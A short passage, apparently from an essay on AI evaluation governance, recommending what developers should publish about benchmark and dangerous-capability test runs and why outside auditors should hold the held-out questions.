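For ordinary capability benchmarks with public test items, full publication is best because there is little left to protect. If the items are private, the developer can still publish the number of candidates, each model's budget, the table of marks, and the final prompt with any copied questions removed. Dangerous-capability tests call for both auditor access and published digests, so that auditors can read the log and the developer can't alter it between audits. Outside control of the held-out questions is still needed in every case, because a developer can leave a whole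 search out of the log.
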